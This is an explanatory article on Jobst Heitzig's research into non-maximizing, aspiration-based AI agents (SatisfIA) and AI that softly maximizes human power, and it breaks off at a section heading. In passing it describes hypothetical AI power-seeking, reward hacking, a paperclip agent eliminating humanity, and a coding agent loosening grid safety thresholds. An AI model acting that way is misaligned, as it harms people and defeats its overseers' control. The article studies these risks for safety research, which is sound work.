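# Jobst Heitzig on non-maximizing AI agents, human power and social choice

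## Who is Jobst Heitzig, and why does he think maximizing agents are unsafe?

Jobst Heitzig is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. He has published on game theory, voting, networks and climate policy, and in 2023 he turned to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. His central claim is that nobody should build a powerful AI system whose task is to make some number as large as possible. He led SatisfIA, a volunteer project on AI agents that keep certain quantities within limits set by a user. More recently he has proposed agents that look after people's power to pursue their own goals, and he has argued for using the theory of voting to decide whose values an AI should follow.

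### From climate research to AI

Heitzig took his doctorate in mathematics in Hannover in 2002. He then spent five years at Germany's national statistical office, developing methods to protect privacy in published data, and three years at the development bank KfW, according to PIK's short CV, *Dr. Jobst Heitzig* (2026). He joined PIK in 2010 and now leads its working group on behavioural game theory. He is also the main developer of vodle, an app for group decisions, according to his PIK staff page.

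Much of his climate research concerns free-riding, in which a country gains from other countries' emission cuts without making any itself. A 2011 paper proposed strategies to deter this. Two later papers are closer to his work on AI. One, from 2016, treated managing the Earth system as staying within a region of desirable states. The other, from 2019, looked for sustainable policies in a simulated world using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Heitzig later came out against reward maximization.

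Heitzig explains why he moved into AI safety in *Jobst Heitzig*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. He was frustrated by the lack of collective action on climate despite a vast academic literature, and he wanted a subject where his work would make more difference. AI safety suited his training in game theory, social choice and formal ethics, and he considers it the most urgent global problem because of its "all-or-nothing nature".

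### The SatisfIA project

SatisfIA grew out of a two-month internship in which Clément Dumas, supervised by Heitzig, modified standard learning algorithms so that an agent would aim for a given average reward rather than the highest one. Dumas reported in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) that the approach showed promise when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few gambles, but fell short in more complex settings. This is partly because an agent that aims for a number needs accurate estimates of how much reward each action will bring, while a maximizer only needs to know which action is best.

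In November 2023 Heitzig looked for collaborators through AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which volunteers form teams around research projects. His call, *SatisfIA*, gives an example of the kind of goal he has in mind. A household robot should make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes, for at most one dollar and with at least a 95 percent chance of success, rather than make as much tea as possible, as fast and cheaply as possible.

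Heitzig then set learning aside and gave his agents a ready-made description of their surroundings to plan with. He credits this change partly to comments from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. By spring 2024, about a dozen people were working on the project for a few hours a week. According to the SatisfIA website, the team has about 15 volunteers, is seeking funding, and has AI Safety Camp, the mentoring programme SPAR and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris as partners. The team produced a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong and a conference paper, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024). The latest post in the sequence listed on Heitzig's LessWrong page (*Jobst Heitzig*) is from July 2024, and his project for the 2026 camp was about human power instead.

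### What a maximizing agent is

In this literature, an agent is a machine that observes its surroundings, chooses actions using a decision algorithm, and carries them out. The tea-making robot, for example, has a world model that describes the states the kitchen can be in, the actions open to the robot, and how likely each next state is after each action. Dima and colleagues write T(s, a)(s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Together, the world model and the policy determine the probability of every course of events, and therefore the average value of anything one might measure.

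An objective function scores every course of events with a single number. A maximizer searches for the action or policy with the highest expected score.

Researchers have proposed milder designs than maximizers. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected result reaches a threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected return. Both still need an objective function to rank the options, and SatisfIA set out to do without one.

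### The argument against maximizing

Heitzig's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Any objective function that people write down, or that an agent learns from them, will differ at least slightly from what they value.
2. A capable agent that maximizes the function will seek out extreme outcomes, because the highest scores tend to lie there.
3. At the extremes, the gap between the function and people's values does the most damage.
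4. Therefore a powerful agent should not maximize any such function.

In the opening post of the sequence, SatisfIA gave four reasons to expect the function to be wrong. There may be no universal moral truths for it to capture. People have long tried and failed to agree on values. Even a correct moral theory might not translate into something a computer can evaluate. And even if someone wrote the formula down, it might be too complicated for anyone to check that the agent follows it. This last reason is more about obedience than values, and it would also apply to a complicated set of constraints.

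The other two premises rest on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Optimising for Trouble* (2026), an episode of the podcast Game Changer, Heitzig discussed cases ranging from software that amplifies hate speech to software that mismanages infrastructure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about many attributes of the world and an agent whose objective function includes only some of them. They prove that if resources are limited and the agent's optimization converges, every attribute missing from the function ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on something the function rewards, and score higher.

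### A shopping trip with the wrong list

The SatisfIA team built two damage models of its own. In the simpler one, from SatisfIA's *Damages from misaligned optimization* (2024), an agent shops for a household and decides what fraction f of a fixed budget to spend on each of k goods. Apart from a constant, the household's true utility is

u = c₁ log f₁ + c₂ log f₂ + … + cₖ log fₖ

where each weight c measures how much the household values that good. The best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights: if C is their sum, good j should get the share cⱼ/C. But the agent has only estimates ĉ of the weights, with sum Ĉ. It maximizes the utility function that it has, spends ĉⱼ/Ĉ on good j, and costs the household

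L = Σ cⱼ log [ (cⱼ/C) / (ĉⱼ/Ĉ) ]

Apart from the factor C, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

In SatisfIA's illustrative values, two goods have true weights of 3 and 6 but estimated weights of 0.2 and 1.2. The household wants a third of the budget spent on the first good, A, but the agent spends a seventh, so the loss is about 1.03. If the estimate for A is so low that the agent spends only one percent of the budget on it, the loss is about 8.1, and at a millionth of the budget it is about 36. If the agent leaves A out entirely, the loss is infinite.

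That last result depends on the logarithm, which makes every good a necessity, so no quantity of B can make up for having no A. If utility grew with the square root of each share, with the same weights, forgetting A would leave the household with only about 11 percent less utility than it could have had. The logarithm may be right for a necessity like drinking water, but it is wrong for marmalade. So whether forgetting a value is catastrophic depends on whether people can do without it, and the model is built on the assumption that they can't.

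This agent also does not look for extremes. Because of diminishing returns, it buys some of everything it believes to be valuable, and it neglects a good only if it greatly underestimates that good's value. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is better evidence for the claim that maximizers push towards extremes.

SatisfIA also simulated how wrong the estimates must be before maximizing becomes a bad idea. The team drew true weights and estimates at random, ranked random budgets by their estimated utility, and averaged the true utility found at each rank. A parameter σ set the size of the errors. With σ at 1, average true utility rose all the way up the ranking, reaching about −50 at rank 200 and about −37 at the top. With σ at 3, average true utility rose until about rank 950 and then fell sharply over the last 50 ranks, so an agent would have done better with the budget at the 95th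 percentile than with the one it ranked highest.

Because σ is measured on a logarithmic scale, a value of 1 means that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 2.7, and a value of 3 means a factor of about 20. In this model, an agent should maximize even if it misjudges its client's values by a factor of 2.7, which is a large error. So the first premise, that the objective will be slightly wrong, is not enough here to show that the agent shouldn't maximize.

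The agent in the simulation also takes its estimates at face value. An agent that knew how large its errors tend to be would correct for them. Suppose the true weights vary with a spread of 1 on the same scale and σ is 3. By Bayes' rule, the agent should then reduce an estimate of 20 times the typical value to about 1.35 times. SatisfIA expected no Goodhart effect in an agent that does this correctly, and a possible one in an agent that is mistaken about its own errors. Another possible remedy, then, is to keep maximizing but account for uncertainty correctly. Heitzig's side can reply that nobody knows how errors in a description of human values are distributed. This is a serious objection, but it is a claim about the world that can't be tested with the model.

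The team's other model imitates learning from human feedback. A person ranks 20 example states of a world with five variables, with some noise, and the agent reconstructs an objective function from the ranking. The team then compared the agent's favourite among 1,000 new states with the person's true preferences. In about a quarter of 100 runs, the favourite was among the 100 best states, and in about a quarter it was among the 200 worst. SatisfIA called this worse than random, since a random pick lands among the 200 worst only 20 percent of the time. That reads too much into 100 runs, where chance alone easily moves such a share by four or five points. A random pick would also land among the 100 best only 10 percent of the time. And the agent's task was hopeless, because it had to find 1,024 coefficients from the order of 20 examples. The simulation does illustrate that a badly informed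 maximizer's favourite is often excellent and often terrible.

Heitzig has since added a reason that does not depend on such models. In his project description for the 2026 AI Safety Camp, he argued that an agent that maximizes utility will seek power, because power helps with almost any objective, and that people will lose power as a result.

### The working hypotheses

The sequence builds on working hypotheses that SatisfIA asked readers to accept for the sake of argument. The main one is that an artificial general intelligence must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world, which is the conclusion above stated as a prohibition. The AI may still optimize a property of its own policy, such as how random its choices are.

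The next hypothesis, which has the largest consequences for engineering, is that programmers should write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the world model, so that they know in advance how the agent decides and can prove things about it. That rules out a single large neural network that learns everything at once. SatisfIA acknowledged that systems built on language models do not have this modular form, so its designs would need a different kind of machine and would not fix existing chatbots.

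The remaining hypotheses set the research programme. The team would start by assuming a good world model and deal with learning later. It would look for safety criteria that do not depend on human values, such as how much an action changes the environment or how novel it is, and aim for guarantees about what the agent does. It would calculate step by step, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states and no computer could search them all.

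The SatisfIA team named two weak points in this approach. First, an agent forbidden to maximize might get another agent to do it, a problem the team left for later. Second, the safety criteria can go wrong like any other objective. In *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the team warned that a combined safety score might leave something out, and recommended that an agent keep some randomness in its choices and not maximize the score.

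### Is every coherent agent a maximizer anyway?

Critics have told Heitzig that an agent that optimizes nothing is not a coherent idea. They rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms of consistency, its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks the axioms seems open to exploitation, because someone could lead it through a circle of trades that it welcomes one by one but that leave it poorer. The critics conclude that a highly capable agent would not tolerate this, and so will be a maximizer even if its designers call it something else.

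Heitzig replies that an agent can be described as maximizing a function without choosing its behaviour that way. For any deterministic program, we can define a function that equals 1 when the output is the one the program in fact gives and 0 otherwise. The program "maximizes" this function, and a thermostat maximizes one of the same kind, but such functions are constructed from the behaviour afterwards. The danger he has in mind arises when an agent, or the process that trains it, starts from a function and picks behaviour by searching for the maximum. SatisfIA included this condition in its definition of a maximizer for that reason.

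This is correct, but it answers a weaker objection than the one the theorem supports. Heitzig's trick function scores outputs, while the theorem is about functions that score outcomes. An agent with no explicit objective might still act, in every situation, as if it were driving the world towards one kind of outcome. The extremes would then occur however the agent made its decisions.

A better defence is that agents of Heitzig's type do break the axioms. Suppose such an agent is asked to get one apple on average. It will accept a coin toss between no apples and two, but refuse a certain zero or a certain two. No maximizer of expected utility can have those preferences, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two results' utilities and cannot exceed both. To exploit this, a trader might wait until the coin has come up two and then offer another toss for a small fee, and an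 agent that applied its original goal afresh would keep paying. An agent that remembers that the first toss was part of its plan has no reason to pay. Heitzig makes the general point that preferences violating the axioms harm an agent only if it acts on them like an automaton.

The objection shows that "non-maximizing" describes how an agent decides, and that nobody can verify it just by watching the agent for a while. It doesn't show that capable agents must maximize.

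Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the danger comes from goals that conflict with ours, whether or not an agent maximizes them. An agent whose goal is to make exactly one billion paperclips might still get rid of humanity to improve its odds of reaching a billion. Heitzig grants that power is useful for many kinds of goal, but says he has yet to see a formal argument that a non-maximizer would pursue it as readily as a maximizer. In the paperclip case, he would have the user ask for a probability of success well below 100 percent, so that the agent has no need to get as close to certainty as possible. Yet his own tea order asks for at least 95 percent, which also permits 99.999 percent. The probability the robot aims for depends on how it chooses among all the policies that would satisfy the order.

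## How can an agent pursue a goal without maximizing anything?

Many different policies can fulfil a tea order that asks for at least a 95 percent chance of success. SatisfIA's algorithm limits the agent to those policies but doesn't determine which one it follows, and designers can use that freedom to make the agent safer. The agent always has an aspiration for the rest of the task, which it updates after each action.

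### One metric and one target

Suppose the agent tracks a single evaluation metric, the number of apples it brings home, and its aspiration is an expected total of 6. Before acting, it uses its world model to compute the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. With one metric, the feasibility set is the interval between these two numbers.

The agent then picks an action freely. Say this action can yield 7 to 10 apples. An expected total of 6 is no longer possible after it, so the agent sets the action's aspiration to 7, the nearest feasible value. To make up for the excess, it also picks a counteracting action that yields too little. If the counteracting action can yield 0 to 4 apples, its aspiration is 4. The agent takes the free action with probability 2/3 and the counteracting one with probability 1/3, because 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6. If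 the free action's interval had contained 6, the agent would not have needed the counteracting action.

If the agent takes the free action, it moves with equal chance to a state with the interval 6 to 10 or one with the interval 8 to 10. The aspiration of 7 was at the bottom of the action's interval, so the next aspiration is at the bottom of the new state's interval, at 6 or 8. These average 7, the original aspiration. In general, if an aspiration lies a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, the next one lies the same fraction of the way up the next state's interval.

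SatisfIA proved that this works by reasoning backwards from the end of the task. In a final state nothing more can happen, so the only feasible aspiration is 0 and the agent fulfils it. Now assume that the agent fulfils its aspiration from every state s′ that could follow action a in state s. Let V₋ and V₊ be the ends of a state's interval, Q₋ and Q₊ the ends of an action's interval, and δ the change in the metric along the way. The expected total after the action is then

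Σ T(s, a)(s′) · [ δ + V₋(s′) + λ (V₊(s′) − V₋(s′)) ] = Q₋(s, a) + λ (Q₊(s, a) − Q₋(s, a))

The two sides are equal because the lowest expected total after an action is the average, over possible next states, of δ plus that state's lowest expected total, and the same holds for the highest. The right-hand side is the action's aspiration. Randomizing between the two actions makes their aspirations average to the state's aspiration, and the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. So if the original aspiration is feasible and the world model is correct, the expected total equals the original aspiration.

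This guarantee covers the goal but not safety. A much cruder agent would also satisfy it by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizing or minimizing throughout. SatisfIA points out that such an agent, told to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level, might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

The stepwise algorithm is milder, but it can still lead to extremes. In the apple example, the free action leaves the agent's aspiration at the bottom of its interval, so the agent has to minimize from then on. After the counteracting action, it has to maximize. SatisfIA acknowledged this and suggested computing the intervals from two more moderate policies.

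Few tasks need an exact target, so the team let users state an interval instead, such as 19 to 23 apples. The agent applies the same procedure to the interval's midpoint and never widens the interval, which keeps every mixture of actions within the original limits.

### Several metrics at once

Dima and colleagues extended the method to any number d of evaluation metrics in their 2024 paper, which they slightly corrected in February 2025. The aspiration is now a convex set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In their example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro per item. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the cost, the aspiration set is

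{ (o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10 }

The user doesn't have to say how many euros an orange is worth, because the set contains every trade-off the user would accept. But the constraints apply to expected totals, so the agent may spend twelve euros on one trip if it was equally likely to spend eight.

With several metrics, a feasibility set can have very many corners, so the agent uses a simpler region inside it. For d metrics, the agent computes d + 1 reference policies in advance. Their expected totals from a given state form the corners of a simplex (a triangle for two metrics, a tetrahedron for three). Every point in the simplex is feasible because the agent could reach it by mixing the reference policies. Dima and colleagues prove that for any feasible goal there are d + 1 deterministic policies whose simplex overlaps the aspiration set.

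In each state, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one action freely and one counteracting action for each corner of the state's simplex. A counteracting action qualifies if its own simplex meets the line from the centre of the aspiration set to that corner.
2. For each of these candidates, it shifts a copy of the aspiration set into the action's simplex and shrinks the copy if it does not fit.
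3. It computes probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of the copies inside the original aspiration set, and makes the free action as likely as possible.
4. It draws an action at random with these probabilities and observes the next state. It then moves the centre of the action's aspiration set to the matching point in the new state's simplex, and shrinks the set again if necessary.

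Step 3 always has a solution because the centre of the aspiration set lies inside the state's simplex, where shifts towards all the corners can cancel out. Shrinking uses up leeway, and the paper proposes a schedule that uses it evenly over the remaining steps. In a demonstration on a 5-by-5 grid with two random metrics and ten moves, the aspiration shrank smoothly to a point still inside the original set.

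The paper also proves upper bounds on the computation each decision takes. If the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time at most proportional to d⁴ times the number of actions, and updating the aspiration takes time at most proportional to d³. Both bounds also contain a factor for numerical precision. The number of states affects only the preparation, where the work for each reference policy grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

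The search for suitable reference policies computes one policy after another, each aimed at a side of the aspiration that the earlier ones left open, until the policies surround it. Dima and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the number of attempts grows in proportion to d. They tested this in random worlds with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible results per action, running 1,000 simulations for each d from 1 to 8. The average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, the number expected if the policies' totals were scattered evenly in all directions around the aspiration.

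These tests were easy in that the aspiration lay near the middle of what was feasible. Each metric changed by a random amount between 0 and 1 per step, so ten steps add up to about 5, and the aspiration was 5 for every metric. An aspiration near the edge has few policies beyond it, so surrounding it could take many more attempts.

### Using the remaining freedom

The agent can choose the free action by any rule, and it also has some choice among the counteracting actions. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for these choices.

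One is the variance of the total. A household that eats 21 apples a week can live with 19 this week and 23 the next, but not with none this week and 42 the next. The agent can compute the variance step by step, much as it computes expected totals, but only if it knows its own later choices. The paper's supplement therefore contains a version of the algorithm that works out all the action probabilities before drawing an action.

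Another criterion, the disordering potential, is about safety. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. It is zero in final states, and elsewhere

H(s) = log Σₐ exp H(s, a)

H(s, a) = Σ T(s, a)(s′) · [ −log T(s, a)(s′) + H(s′) ]

where the sums run over actions a and next states s′. Suppose one move remains, and the agent can either do something with a certain result or toss a fair coin. The two actions have values of 0 and log 2, so the state has a disordering potential of log (1 + 2) = log 3, the entropy of three equally likely outcomes. If every action has a certain result, the disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of paths the agent could take. An agent that prefers low values therefore avoids situations in which it would have many options, which is loosely a way of avoiding power.

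The measure treats all distinguishable futures alike. If a world model distinguished a thousand arrangements of tea leaves but had only one state for a kitchen fire, stirring the tea would look far more dangerous than starting a fire. Someone has to decide which differences matter in the world model, so the measure still depends on human values.

The agent could also stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar tasks. The paper measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *MONA* (2025) includes a table of methods against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in ways nobody intended. It argues there that such distances are unrelated to risk and hard to tune. A departure from normal behaviour can indeed be disastrous even if it is small, or harmless even if it is large.

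In the SatisfIA team's own calculations, two criteria designed to prevent extreme actions failed to do so. The agent had a week to bring home 14 apples and could harvest or eat up to six a day. Under the first criterion, which favoured actions that keep the aspiration near the middle of its interval, the agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then did nothing. Under the second, which favoured small daily harvests, it did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth, and then had to harvest six on each of the last two. The criteria failed because each was based on only one step at a time, unlike the variance and the disordering potential.

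Partly because criteria can fail like this, the team combines them softly. The agent draws each candidate action with a probability proportional to

exp( −β Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ(a) )

where gⱼ(a) is the action's score on criterion j (lower is better), αⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and β sets how strongly the scores count. A low β leaves the choice almost random, and a very high β would amount to minimizing the combined score.

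The drawback of softness is that even the worst action keeps some probability. If an agent favors a safe action over a harmful one at odds of 150 to 1, it will almost certainly take the harmful one at least once in 1,000 such decisions. SatisfIA also considered discarding the actions that score badly on one criterion before drawing at random from the rest. That would remove the harmful action, as long as some criterion measures the harm.

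### Satisficers, quantilizers and other mild designs

A satisficer that has to get at least 6 apples may stop at 6, but it may also maximize, since the maximum also meets the threshold. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. An agent that aims for exactly 6 apples would miss its target if it did this. If the user sets an aspiration interval that reaches up to the maximum, the agent starts out as a satisficer, but the upper end of the interval can later drop below the maximum as the interval shrinks.

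A quantilizer set to the top one percent can make any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so if one plan in a million is catastrophic in that distribution, the risk of choosing a catastrophic plan is at most one in 10,000. *MONA* adds that the method needs reliable estimates of returns and that "good enough" is hard to define.

Heitzig also doubts that choosing at random among whole plans is practical in a complex world, because there are too many of them, and he thinks dangerous plans may not be rare among those that succeed. He accepts an argument by the researcher Alex Turner that satisficers and quantilizers tend to seek power.

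His own paper seems to contradict him when it calls random choice among adequate actions a useful safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Which view is right depends on the task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an untrained robot that acts at random, falls over and harms nobody. But choosing at random among plans that would cure cancer is different, because only very capable plans would succeed, so Heitzig's doubt seems justified for hard tasks.

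Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective function causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. The basic version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of another, and a second version relaxes this assumption for groups of similar outcomes. They also prove that an agent that stays close enough to a harmless base policy can do better than that policy, even with a poor objective function. These results support Heitzig's case against maximizing, but the remedy keeps the objective function and limits how hard the agent pursues it. The paper proves that a suitable limit exists for some objective function but doesn't explain how to find it.

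In an example from the same paper, a coding agent told to reduce power cuts on an electricity grid loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. An agent with an aspiration, such as keeping the expected number of power cuts between two and five a year, could do the same. It would have no reason to push the number to zero, and other policies would also fulfil the aspiration, but only its safety criteria could steer it towards those policies.

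*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps maximization but changes what the agent believes. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a very large negative reward possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids untried schemes that could plausibly lead to that loss, and if its prospects fall below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall relative to its best mentor approaches zero over time, and that its own planning never causes a simple, checkable kind of event before a mentor has caused one. SatisfIA has no comparable theorem about unfamiliar dangers. Ebtekar and Cohen's result depends on having a safe mentor, though, and an agent that never causes such events first may be of little use where nobody knows what to do.

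Thresholds can also be useful inside today's language models. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that requires a model's reasoning to reach a minimum safety score. Maximizing the score could make the answers overly cautious and the reasoning worse. The method applies satisficing to one part of a system, and it doesn't need the separation between world model and decision algorithm that Heitzig's designs require.

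### Learning instead of planning

All of these guarantees assume that the agent already knows how likely each result is. In 2023, Dumas ran experiments without this assumption during a bachelor's internship, which he summarizes in *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*. He modified Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much total reward to expect after each action. The standard agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Dumas's simplest version aimed, at every step, for a point a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. If no action's estimate matched that point, the agent chose randomly between two actions.

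This worked in repeated gambles (bandit problems), where the agent's choices do not affect what comes later. Average reward rose in a straight line with λ, so a λ of one half produced a result halfway between the worst and the best. In a boat-racing game and a small grid world, reward followed a curve instead. In one simple world that Dumas analysed, reward was 20λ², so a λ of one half produced 5 out of a possible 20. A user could not tell in advance how much reward a given λ would produce.

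Dumas therefore gave the agent a target for the whole task. Subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives fails if the agent overshoots. Suppose the target is 10 and the first reward is either 15 or 1, with equal chance. The agent can make up the missing 9 after the low reward, but it cannot give back the extra 5 after the high one, so it averages 12.5. Rescaling the target, as the later planning algorithm does, solves this in theory, but in training the agents underestimated how much reward was available. They took the actions with the highest rewards early in each episode, overshot, and later learned to avoid reward towards the end of episodes.

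Plain subtraction was more stable in practice, despite its flaw. In a final version, Dumas trained two bounding policies separately. Rescaling then matched subtraction in the bandit problems and the boat race, but it needed a million training steps instead of 100,000. The agent still did poorly in the grid world. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary signs that learning can work with a single metric, but they have not shown that it works with several.

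### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorems cover worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and never returns to an earlier one. Designers can easily meet the last condition by making the time part of the state, although this multiplies the number of states. Knowing the current state is much harder for a robot in a kitchen, and even harder for an agent that deals with people whose plans it cannot see.

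The world model also has to be right. If the free action in the apple example leads to the better state 90 percent of the time instead of half the time, an agent aiming for 6 apples gets about 6.5 on average. That miss is small, but SatisfIA has no general bound on how far the total can be from the target when the model is wrong.

A guarantee about averages still allows rare disasters. Dima and colleagues partly address this by treating events as metrics. A metric that is 1 if a certain accident happens and 0 otherwise has an expected total equal to the accident's probability, so a user can require that probability to stay below one in a million. But the user has to think of the accident first, and Heitzig came to distrust objective functions because it is hard to list everything that matters.

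The method also still involves some maximizing. With one metric, the standard intervals come from the policies that would maximize and minimize the total, and with several metrics, each reference policy comes from a search for the best action in some direction. The agent normally computes these policies only to learn what is feasible, but it has to follow one whenever its aspiration ends up at a corner. A maximum computed from a flawed world model is also likely to be too high, because the search favours actions whose results the model overestimates. More moderate reference policies would reduce both problems, but the agent could then reach fewer goals.

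The biggest gap is that no published SatisfIA experiment shows that the safety criteria reduce harm. The paper's tests concern computing time, and the grid demonstration shows only that the aspirations behave as intended. SatisfIA announced a post introducing test environments for the criteria, but it is not among the five posts listed in the sequence's index, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends measuring how much performance a safer design loses, ideally under conditions close to real use. SatisfIA has published no such measurement.

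In *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a short sketch from 2024, the team handles complex environments by having the agent plan on several levels. A high-level action such as "buy six apples from this merchant" becomes an aspiration for a lower level, which has its own smaller world model and its own limits, for instance on waiting time. Each level then has far fewer states to consider. The sketch does not prove that the guarantee still holds when a lower level misses its aspiration. The danger that Heitzig wants to remove would also return if the top level maximized an objective, and Dima and colleagues mention that aspirations could serve as subtasks in such a system.

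## What would an AI that softly maximizes human power do?

An agent with aspirations has nothing to do until a user gives it a goal. Since 2025 Heitzig has worked with Ram Potham, an independent researcher, on an AI whose standing purpose is to keep people able to pursue whatever goals they may have. The AI, which they call the robot, estimates how much power each of its actions would leave people with in the long run, and is more likely to take the actions it estimates would leave them with more. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) introduced the idea and tried it in a small simulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) rebuilt the theory from axioms.

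The robot has a set of goals a person might have and a model of how the person would act if they had each one. It does not guess which goal the person actually has, because people's goals change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour. For example, the robot can predict which platform a traveller in a railway station would look for if they wanted to go to Berlin, and which if they wanted to go to Prague. It can then work out that repairing the departure board would help in both cases.

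### Measuring power in bits

A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability C for a goal is 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise it is the probability that they will attain the goal, with a discount for each step of delay. This probability allows for the person's mistakes, other people's behaviour and the robot's own later actions. The person's individual power is

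I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals g. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Now suppose they can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, so that there are four goals in all and they can attain any of them with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Power should rise with every capability. It should not depend on what the goals are, and goals that are out of reach should not affect it. If a person is equally capable of a goal in two situations, that goal should not affect how their power in the two compares. These axioms imply a sum over goals. Another axiom, reliability preference, requires power to rise when a person becomes more capable of an easy goal and equally less capable of a hard one. Together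 with the requirement that discounting all capabilities equally changes no comparison, this axiom forces the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. With the logarithm, a person's power across two unrelated parts of life is the sum of their power in each.

Reliability preference is the axiom most open to dispute. A patient whose only important goal is an unlikely recovery would not feel more powerful if recovery became less likely and a trip to the shops became more likely.

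To combine the power of different people, the robot computes

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people. The main axioms behind this formula are that everyone counts alike, that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have one bit each, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses their bit, their term alone becomes 1, and no gain to the other can make up for it.

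This protection weakens as the population grows. With three people at one bit each, the robot could take one person's last bit if it raised the other two above two bits each. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others with one bit each can never make up for that loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For this guarantee to cover eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. People who start with more power get less weight, but even at 10 bits each, large enough gains to 513 of them would outweigh one person's last bit.

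Finally, the robot combines power over time and across uncertain futures:

L(sₜ) = −log₂ E [ ( Σ γᵤ 2^(−ηP(sᵤ)) )^ρ ]

Here E is the average over possible futures, the sum runs over all times u from the present t onwards, and γᵤ is a weight that shrinks as u gets further away. The axioms leave open whether the robot should be averse, neutral or favourable to swings in power over time, and likewise to uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion to both, which makes η and ρ positive. Setting the sizes of η and ρ, along with ζ, ξ and the discount rates of people and robot, requires value judgements.

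The robot then takes each action a with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is its estimate of long-term human power after that action. With β = 5, the value in the 2025 simulation, an action is 32 times as likely as another whose Q is one bit lower.

### What the theory predicts

Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to limit the number of options it offers, because people choose less accurately from long menus. If β_h measures how accurately a person chooses, the best number of options is about

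k = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives 19 options, from which a person would pick the one they wanted only about 53 percent of the time. With six options they would get it right 80 percent of the time, yet the formula gives them less power, 1.9 bits instead of 2.4. At ζ = 2, people choose wrongly from the best menu nearly half the time, unless it is very short. A higher ζ would fix this, so ζ needs testing against how people actually want to choose.

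The prediction that the robot will ask for confirmation is more convincing. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 percent. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for either of two goals is 0.89. If the robot asks for one confirmation and starts again when the reply conflicts with the order, capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the delay and the chance of a mistaken "no" outweigh the benefit. The robot will therefore most likely ask for one confirmation before it acts.

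The robot also has a reason to make binding commitments. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a careful person can get either task and has one bit of power. If it simply does A, the person has zero bits. If it secretly decides what each button does, the person has to guess, and their power falls to −1 bit.

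When the robot divides resources between two people, it splits them equally as long as power grows in proportion to resources or more slowly. If power grows much faster than resources, the split can become unequal. In one of the 2025 examples, where a person's power equals the square of their share, the robot gives everything to one person. So an aversion to inequality in power doesn't always prevent concentration of wealth.

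### The test with a key and a locked door

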